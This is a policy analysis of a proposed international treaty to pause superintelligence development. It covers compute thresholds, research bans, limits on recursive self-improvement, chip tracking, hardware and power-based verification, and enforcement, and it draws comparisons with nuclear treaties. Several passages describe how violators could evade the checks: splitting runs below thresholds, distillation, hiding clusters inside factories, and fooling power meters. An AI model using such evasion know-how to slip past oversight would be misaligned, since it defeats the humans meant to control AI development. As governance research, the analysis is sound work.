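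| Yearly improvement | Limit needed after 1 year | Limit needed after 3 years | Time for 16 H100s to reach the 3-year figure | Years until the limit meets the monitoring line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days | 2.6 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1 day | 2.1 |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^18 | 8 minutes | 1.2 |

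The lowest rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which also looked for a change of pace at several dates between 2016 and 2020 and found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The other three come from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To isolate the effect of compute, the researchers first looked at families of models that share the same training methods. Multiplying compute by ten added about 0.39 points. Better methods, with compute held fixed, added about 0.30 points a year, so a year of better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6.

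That estimate is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. Depending on the family, the yearly improvement could be from 1 to 50 times. The figure of 9 is their central estimate when they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models. A treaty's drafters would still have to pick a rate, and 6 seems a better guess than 3.

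Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another such invention would require immediately lowering the limit from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23, and inspectors might not learn of the invention for months.

The limit may not have to fall as fast as the table suggests, which would help the treaty. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little for small training runs and much more for large ones. His made-up example is a design that saves a tenth of the compute at 10^20 FLOP but three quarters of it at 10^25. If most improvements are like this, a method that helps the largest companies would do less for somebody training secretly below 10^22 FLOP. Ho and colleagues assumed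 that the rate of improvement is the same for training runs of every size because they didn't have enough data to check.

Lowering the limit is also a political problem. Under the draft, a lasting change requires the consent of both the United States and China. The head of the technical body could lower the limit alone in an emergency, but only for 30 days. If either government had companies that profited from training just below the limit, it could veto a change, and the limit would become less effective as methods improved.

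### Anthropic's disclosure and the legal thresholds

Existing laws already have this problem. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

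California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. By that definition, most of this year's Claude models are not frontier models. McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold on its own had also left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has instead proposed 10^25, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible, though it would also bind those competitors.

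In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" models leaves room for exceptions, and that the strongest ones may well have used more than 10^26 operations. He also had to guess what kind of operation Anthropic was counting. Chips can do more operations a second on shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer could report very different totals for similar work. The draft treaty addresses this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

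This is a bigger problem for Aguirre's cap than for the lower one. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would allow a training run more than ten times as large as those behind most of this year's Claude models, so his outright ban would not have stopped any of them, though his requirement for approval might have. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is still a hundred times over the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, but if the computing power needed for the same ability falls sixfold each year, developers could train an equally capable model within that limit in 2.6 years.

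| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule or model |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring starts in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 | Their limit on further training of older models |
| 10^24 | Their ban on new training |
| 3 to 5 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B |
| 10^25 | EU presumption of systemic risk; Anthropic's proposed threshold |
| 10^26 | California's threshold; above most Claude models released in 2026 |
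| 10^27 | Aguirre's ban |

### What the count leaves out

A limit on training compute doesn't cover the computing power used to run a model afterwards. A model given an hour to think can solve problems that it can't solve in a minute. The UK AI Security Institute usually caps how much compute an agent may use during a test. When its researchers raised the cap in *More compute, more capability*, they found that agents could solve harder tasks and that the frontier seemed to advance at a different speed. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much compute is used to run them.

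Aguirre's limit on operations per second would stop one system from running extremely fast, though inspectors would have to decide when a thousand cooperating copies count as one system. The draft treaty contains no such limit on using older models, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep the AI services they have. One reason they want to stop development early is that if developers first train a model that is dangerous to run, governments will need much more invasive controls on its use.

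Some training compute can also go uncounted. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, which can make the small model more capable than its own training compute would suggest. The 50 to 100 large models from before the treaty could serve as teachers. A developer might also split one long training programme into many short runs. A hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP, each continuing from the last, would total nearly 10^24 FLOP without any single run reaching the monitoring threshold. The draft forbids research into methods designed to evade the thresholds, but it would be simpler to add up all the training that a set of weights has ever received, including the operations that produced its teacher's answers.

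Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first training stage. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published his company's figures for it on 22 November. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would not weaken as training methods improve, because a developer with a better method would reach it using less compute but would still have to stop there. Developers can also monitor the loss during training. But the measure ignores reinforcement learning, as Kaplan notes, so a company could stop the first stage of training at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model far more capable. Rivals would also have to agree on which text to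 use to measure loss. A treaty could sensibly combine the two limits, using compute to decide whether a run may start and loss to decide whether to end it early.

Whichever measure governments choose, they should apply it to training rather than release. The charts Anthropic published in reply to Pachocki include three models from August, September and November that nobody outside the company has used. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

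### Why the draft also forbids research

AI improves through more computing power and better methods, so a treaty that limits only computing power would still let AI improve through better methods. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some research, although they concede that this is "normally a bad idea". They fear that if nobody stops the research, ordinary home computers will eventually become dangerous, and they don't want governments to monitor those.

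A research ban would help even if a few people carried on in secret. Suppose the ban cut the yearly improvement from 6 times to 1.5 times. The limit would then take more than 11 years, instead of 2.6, to fall to the monitoring line. The ban would also make sudden jumps less likely, and it could cover approaches to AI that need few chips, which a compute limit would miss.

The draft restricts research that would:

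- make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or greatly reduce the compute it needs;
- let developers spread training over many small sites, or evade the thresholds in other ways;
- produce better AI chips, or better ways of making them.

A division of the technical body, with a representative from every member country, would sort this work into "controlled" research, which scientists could do under supervision, and "prohibited" research. It would also tell scientists who asked which category their work fell into. Governments would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research for a particular use, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

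The transformer is a good test of that last exemption. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and tested it mainly on that task. An official would have approved their proposal as research for a specific use, and one of the largest advances in general-purpose AI would have followed. A stricter official would have had to reject anything that might work outside its own field. That would rule out a lot of machine learning, because a method that learns from fewer examples is as useful to a radiologist as to a company building a chatbot. The approved list for medium-sized runs would limit the damage from a mistake, but only above 10^22 FLOP.

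Alignment research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more useful. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it helped make chatbots good products. If a treaty banned every safety method that might also make models more useful, researchers would learn much less during the pause, and the pause would have to last longer.

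The United States has restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under a 1946 law, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if they have never worked for the government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite the weapons export rules that held back private work on encryption until 1996. This example shows that governments can restrict mathematics for a time, but also that they may restrict something people badly need, since encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

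Machine learning is a much larger field than bomb design. Scher and colleagues estimate that 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and that millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Most of them do nothing that would lead to superintelligence, but many would need a ruling to be sure their work was allowed. A lecturer could presumably keep teaching textbook methods but might hesitate to let a doctoral student try to improve them. The restriction on chip-making would reach even further, because factories use some of the same processes to make phone processors.

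These drawbacks may be acceptable to anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is around 10%. A compute limit could hardly last for decades without some restriction on research, but the list of prohibited topics should probably be short at first.

The draft assumes that people do the research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance AI much by themselves. A year later, AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only light supervision. A government can question a scientist or offer her another job, but any customer can use a model already on sale to look for a faster training method. To enforce the research ban, inspectors would now have to monitor what people use existing models for, and the draft was meant to avoid such invasive monitoring.

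### Forbidding only recursive self-improvement

A narrower rule would forbid only recursive self-improvement and leave most scientists alone. In September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement". Four days later his colleague Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, endorsed a softer demand by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Türk wanted countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. More than 20 organisations signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which calls for a common threshold that independent experts would verify. The signatories object that each company now sets its own limit and judges whether it has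 crossed it.

Anthropic agrees in principle. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". A company could accept his version while handing nearly all the work to AI, as long as humans oversaw it.

This rule targets the route to superintelligence that people fear most, without restricting the radiologist or most of the 70,000 conference-goers. It would not block the slower route, in which people do the research and build ever larger models, so a definition of the banned branch would also need a compute limit.

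Recursive self-improvement also needs its own definition. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) explains the term as "AI that can build itself", but software has helped build its own successors for decades. Programmers routinely use a compiler, which turns code into instructions for a chip, to produce its own next version. Nobody thinks this is dangerous, because people write the improvements.

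Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to make the training code faster. Overnight, the agent tries 200 changes, tests them and keeps 12. The company uses the faster code to train its next model, which is better at finding such changes. The engineer chose the goal and approved the result, and the agent did everything in between. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement or ordinary AI-assisted programming depends on how the term is defined.

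One possible test is the share of AI development work that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish this share, along with how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its compute. But it is hard to decide what to count. AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May, but in August it did only 26% of the company's research and development with light supervision. Anthropic would have exceeded a 50% limit on the first measure but been well below it on the second.

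Another test is what kind of work the AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and looking after a training run, from research, which requires someone to make decisions. A law could let AI do all the engineering and reserve the decisions for people. The overnight agent would then be legal if choosing among 200 changes counts as engineering, and illegal if it counts as research. ControlAI's British bill avoids this argument by requiring a person to approve each material stage in advance. That is easier to check, but approval can become a formality if, for example, a researcher approves 500 experiments in an eight-hour day, with less than a minute for each.

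Inspectors could instead measure the resulting pace of progress. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace, but as Cotra explains, the speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than extra compute. METR attributes 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments.

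He uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by AI. If AI doubles the labour and the company also doubles the compute, the rate of progress doubles. Without the extra compute, it would rise by only 46%, since 2^0.55 is about 1.46. Whether the company has crossed the threshold therefore depends on whether the extra compute counts as AI's contribution, since the company may have bought the chips only because AI gave it more ideas to test. Lawyers could argue about that for years. The test also detects self-improvement only after it has begun.

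Tadepalli thinks his result favours limits on the compute that companies use for research and development. Such a limit would slow the loop without anyone having to decide whether a person or a machine had the idea. The overnight agent could still try its 200 changes, but they would use up part of a fixed allowance. Companies would have to separate this compute from what they use to serve customers, and safety experiments would need a separate allowance. The limit would become less effective as researchers learned to run experiments with less compute. This would probably happen more slowly than with a limit on training alone, because a research limit would also restrict the work that produces better methods.

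## Could violations be found and stopped?

A limit on computing power works only if inspectors know where the chips are and what their owners do with them. To enforce a ban on research, inspectors must also know what people are working on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that cheats will evade whichever check is easiest to evade, so a system of checks is only about as good as its weakest part. For example, meters in every declared data centre would not detect the use of chips in an undeclared one.

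### Finding the chips

Scher and colleagues would require governments to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it to a site that foreign inspectors can visit. Owners could keep their chips, though people with small groups would often have to use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies do. Governments would have inspectors at sites with more than 10,000 H100s (or the equivalent in other chips) on the first day, at those with more than 1,000 within 10 days, and at those with more than 100 within 100 days. The smallest groups could take two years, although the draft's deadline for all of them is 120 days.

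Governments could probably find large data centres now, because the buildings, power lines and substations are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI already follows the largest American sites using satellite images and building permits, though public lists of data centres vary in accuracy. A hundred chips, however, fit in a few server cabinets. Officials would need sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and sometimes undercover purchases to find them.

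*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million that could be missing. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster, but a real one would surely be smaller, because a million chips in one place would use more electricity than most nuclear reactors produce. The paper concludes that a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but it can't fully rule out a secret site of that size or one with 10,000.

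American export controls give some idea of how many AI chips are smuggled despite restrictions. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, a range that mostly shows how uncertain the number is. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

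If both the US and Chinese governments wanted the treaty to work, smuggling chips would be harder, because Chinese police would be looking for them too. But if the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it would already have a stock of chips that aren't on any American list. The US government could also hide chips, and it has easier access to them.

Newly made chips are much easier to track because few companies are involved in making them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate production of the special memory the chips need. Under the draft, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.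 Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors confirmed it had been destroyed, because somebody might repair it.

The chip manufacturers already keep production and sales records. Governments would still have to create a shared register, give chips identifiers that are hard to fake, and post inspectors along the supply chain. China's own chip industry would need the most attention because it is growing and American officials know less about it.

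### What 16 chips can do

The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their top speed, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second. They then need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, and about five years to reach 10^24, where the ban starts. (Scher and colleagues get one week and two years, because they assume 50% of top speed and 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles about twice as fast.)

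A cheat could finish in less than five years by waiting for more efficient methods before starting. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, somebody who waits *t* years needs another 4.95/*g*^*t* years to train a model as good as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. The table shows the waiting time that gives the earliest finish.

| Yearly improvement | Best time to start | Training then takes | Finished after |
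|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 years | 11 months | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.2 years | 7 months | 1.8 years |

If a research ban slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the cap on chips would hold for about four years, but at the current factor of roughly 6, it would hold for less than two. Scher and colleagues say the cap might have to be lowered to eight chips. At the faster rate, that would delay a violator by less than five months.

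The result would still be far from superintelligence. The cap's greater weakness is that a cheat could own many groups of 16. A hundred groups that worked together as smoothly as chips in one building would reach 10^24 in 18 days. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for that, and the draft forbids linking the groups or researching better ways to link them. But Baker and colleagues note that developers are getting better at training models across many small sites.

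### Hiding behind a factory

A state that wanted a larger secret project could put it inside a factory that already uses a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers clusters of 20,000 chips, which need about 30 megawatts. An American industrial site that already draws 150 megawatts could plausibly hide one, since the extra load would be only a fifth of its normal use. Inspectors would recognise a data centre once inside, so the problem is deciding which sites to visit.

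Suppose a country has 200 suitable factories and five of them hide chips. Inspectors who choose at random must visit 90 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five. If only one factory hides chips, they must visit 190 for the same chance. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections (visits at short notice to a suspicious site) per country each year, which, if they too are random, give a 41% chance of catching at least one of the five. Good intelligence would improve those odds considerably, because inspectors would not choose at random.

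Whether a 41% chance of getting caught is enough to deter cheating depends on the penalty. By the paper's reasoning, a rational government cheats when the chance of getting caught times the penalty is less than the chance of getting away with it times the gain. At 41%, the penalty has to be nearly one and a half times the gain. No penalty is needed if the government expects superintelligence to kill everyone, but one this large is hard to arrange if it expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world. An essay in War on the Rocks argues from the history of nuclear testing that governments must make a political decision about how much doubt to accept.

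### Inspecting declared data centres

Inspectors can already visit a known data centre, count the chips, install cameras and check that machines are switched off. It's harder to tell what running machines are doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as letting inspectors into buildings, can often substitute for them. If nobody can confirm that chips are doing permitted work, the draft treaty requires the owner to turn them off. This is safe, but if the verification technology isn't ready, a treaty that promised to preserve today's AI services would shut many of them down.

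Inspectors mostly need to distinguish training from ordinary use, called inference, in which a finished model answers questions. Large-scale training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but much smaller groups of chips can serve customers separately. Slow cables between the groups would therefore prevent most training and still allow much ordinary use. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from MIRI, the institute that Soares runs, proposes sealing existing data centres so well that only a few thousand bits a second could leak out. A model with 70 billion eight-bit weights would take more than three years to leak out at 5,000 bits a second.

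Electricity use also provides evidence of what chips are doing. During training, chips calculate together, swap results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In the model used by *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a meter that takes 20 readings a second can detect this rhythm in training but not in ordinary use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200 chip, including 930 genuine five-second recordings and 680 from attempts to fool the method. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tackles the harder problem of comparing a chip's electric current with the work its operator has declared. These laboratory methods are promising, but testing a single chip is much easier than monitoring a working data centre whose owner has months to practise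 deceiving the meter.

Training and use are also becoming harder to distinguish, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model and scoring its answers, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains. A meter also cannot show whether a customer is using the model for a tax return or for banned research, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how hard that would be to monitor.

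A more precise method is to record what passes between the chips. The obvious difficulty is that companies and armies won't show rivals their data. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, suggests a way around this:

1. Devices on the network cables, called taps, record evidence of the work.
2. The owner keeps the recording and gives inspectors only a signed "hash", a short code that would no longer match if somebody altered the recording.
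3. Inspectors later pick random parts of the recording.
4. The owner puts those parts into a secure computer, which checks them against the declared work without showing the inspectors the secrets.

If 1% of the recorded pieces are false, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. This works only if the taps capture everything and the secure computer can recognise a false piece, for example by rerunning part of the declared training and checking whether the result matches.

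Both sides also have to trust the equipment, since a tap could be used to spy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a gateway for the cables that doesn't need a processor both sides trust. It uses simple optical splitters and random numbers that the two sides generate together. Nobody had built a demonstration device when the paper appeared, but the paper estimates that development would take a small team of engineers a few months.

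Chips could also report on their own work. This method would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protecting such functions. Engineers often can't fix hardware flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and colleagues expect that developing secure versions would take two to five years and that installing them would take more time.

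Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified, but they expect cheats to be able to get around the technical checks until much more research is done. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which people try to beat the system. Outsiders should run some of these, because the field is small and overlaps with the treaty's supporters. For example, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford initiative's main report, has authors from more than 20 institutions, including MIRI.

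### People who know

Monitoring chips can't catch every violation, particularly research that needs few of them. The draft would therefore have American and Chinese officials interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that once did AI research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Interviews require no new technology, but people can lie in them. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detectors but decline to recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

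Whistleblowers may be more useful. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 300 people in a secret project had a 1% chance a year of reporting it, independently of the others, there would be a 95% chance each year that at least one of them did. With 30 people, the chance would be 26%. The real figures could be much lower, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about the project.

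The draft offers asylum to informants and their families and voids any contract that forbids them to speak. Governments could set this up quickly, but an engineer at a Chinese military laboratory would still have to contact the inspectors and get out of the country. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that attending one isn't suspicious.

Spying is the only one of these methods that doesn't need the other side's cooperation, and the United States and China already do a lot of it. The draft relies on it heavily. The two countries would each run their own verification effort, and all members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other remote sensing. Smaller countries would have to trust what those two told them.

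### Breakout

The table shows how quickly a cheat could train a model under the same assumptions as the 16-chip example. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' opinion of how easily governments could find a site of each size.

| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 kilowatts | 10 months | 79 years | Quite difficult below this size |
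| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | 3 days | 10 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 150 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |

These figures are fairly reassuring about secret projects. A site small enough to escape notice would need years to match today's largest training runs, unless methods improved a lot. But a government could also break the treaty openly by expelling the inspectors from a declared data centre. With 100,000 chips, it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence, and the developers would probably need many experiments first. To be safe, other governments would still have to respond within weeks.

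The draft requires a member to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and to hand over or disable its large clusters first. A government in a hurry would ignore this. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories instead, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they are optimistic about monitoring and because people would lose the AI services they have now. They also mention chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. That seems the best answer to an open breakout, since nobody would have to attack anything, but it needs secure hardware that doesn't exist yet. Without that hardware, keeping the chips makes the treaty depend much more on a fast response.

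### From sanctions to sabotage

Enforcement would begin with a complaint. The accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the explanation didn't settle the matter, the treaty's Executive Council could order an inspection, require closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. Member states could also freeze assets, refuse visas and go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by hacking it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to say publicly what it was targeting and stop once the threat was over. It could not take territory or try to change the government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

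The council could order an inspection only if the United States and China both agreed, so each could block inspections on its own territory. Members could use force without that agreement, because any member with credible evidence may act first and have the council review the action afterwards. The drafters could reduce this odd imbalance by letting each power demand a fixed number of inspections that the other can't refuse.

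The early steps are also too slow to stop an open breakout. Sanctions can take years to hurt, so against a government a month away from finishing, the practical options are sabotage and force. The draft therefore lets members skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

This raises the objection that the treaty could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that states will defend themselves against a mortal threat whatever the treaty says, and that clear rules make the threat of force more credible and harder to misuse. They cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

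These examples show that powerful states do attack weapons programmes, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American strike on a data centre in China, or a Chinese one in Virginia, could lead to a nuclear war, and a treaty promise not to retaliate would probably do little to prevent one. The threat of force could work against smaller countries, but between the United States and China the treaty has to rely mostly on both governments believing that superintelligence would kill their own people too, which would leave neither with much reason to violate it.

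False alarms are another danger, since a power meter or an informant can be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest that in unclear cases inspectors first ask questions, then look more closely, and then demand a temporary shutdown of the site. These steps would reduce the risk of a government mistakenly bombing a harmless site, such as a weather-forecasting centre, if governments thought they had time for them.

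### Surveillance

The other main objection is that the treaty would require intrusive surveillance and help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise chips. They reply that the present course is worse because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, and that narrow powers, openness and international control would limit abuse.

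Their comparison matters only if someone would otherwise build a superintelligence that obeys its makers, which Scher and colleagues think is unlikely. Anyone less pessimistic than they are about alignment should give the comparison more weight. The government already watches people, but that is a poor reason to let it watch more of them.

The objection that monitoring would intrude on people's freedom is much weaker for chips than for scientists. Two government inspectors work permanently at every American nuclear power station, and slaughterhouses can't operate without inspectors present. Few people would feel less free if data centres had inspectors too. Interviewing scientists about their ideas and recording where they work is more intrusive, especially in countries where they can't refuse or complain to a court. A treaty should limit such monitoring to people with the rare skills a secret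 project would need, and let independent judges review it.

Inspections would also become more intrusive over time, because as AI methods improved, inspectors would have to look for smaller groups of chips. Baker and colleagues think it is probably not viable to prevent a given level of AI capability indefinitely, and see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defences. They say that limits on chip production, and perhaps on expensive experiments, could extend that time, but would have drawbacks. The draft includes both kinds of limit, but its drafters accept that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

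## How did earlier treaties define and police what they banned?

Governments have used treaties to ban weapons and other dangerous things for over a century. Each treaty's drafters had to decide exactly what to forbid and how to detect violations. Together, they have tried most of the approaches people now suggest for superintelligence, with very uneven results.

### Banning what everyone could detect

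Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the open air. In 1954 fallout from an American test hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and contributed to one member's death. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains how public alarm over fallout pushed all three governments into talks on banning nuclear tests altogether, and why those talks failed.

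The problem was verification. In 1958 experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb. The posts would also catch 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. Because a small underground test can look like an earthquake, the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for 20 visits a year, then came down to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy would have accepted five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three and later none. He thought the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

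After nearly five years of talks, the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban and finished in ten days. Article I, as printed in Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests In The Atmosphere* (1963), forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and anywhere else if radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. The treaty has no article on inspections because each side could already detect the banned explosions from outside the other's territory.

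The superpowers permanently stopped testing in the open air, and fallout dropped sharply. France and China did not join the treaty and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980, respectively. *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, by Kimball and Boese, describes two drawbacks of the compromise. Kennedy won over his generals by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests, which went on for three decades. The treaty also removed the most visible part of the arms race, so the public lost interest in a full ban. Diplomats finished one in 1996, but it has never come into force.

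A similar treaty for AI might forbid only training runs in data centres large enough to see from space. Governments could probably agree on it fairly quickly and check compliance with the satellites they already have. But companies would put more effort into methods that need less computing power, much as the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground. The 1963 compromise worked because the fallout came from the tests that everybody could detect, whereas a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if somebody trained it where satellites couldn't see.

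### Counting the ingredients

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, doesn't define a nuclear weapon or explain when preparation becomes manufacture. It does define the states that may keep nuclear weapons as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.

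The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can work without defining a nuclear weapon because inspectors track the materials needed to build one. Members without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for all their uranium and plutonium, and in return they have a right to nuclear power. The agency's inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find there. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb.

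This is the closest model for a limit on computing power, and Scher and colleagues would treat chips in much the same way. But the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the agency hasn't had to keep lowering its figure. If bomb designers reduced the plutonium they needed as fast as AI researchers reduce the computing power they need, by a factor of about 6 a year, the figure would fall from 8 kilograms to 37 grams in three years.

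In 1963 Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated and left in 2003. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and the inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments responded with an additional agreement that lets inspectors look in more places, though countries can choose whether to accept it.

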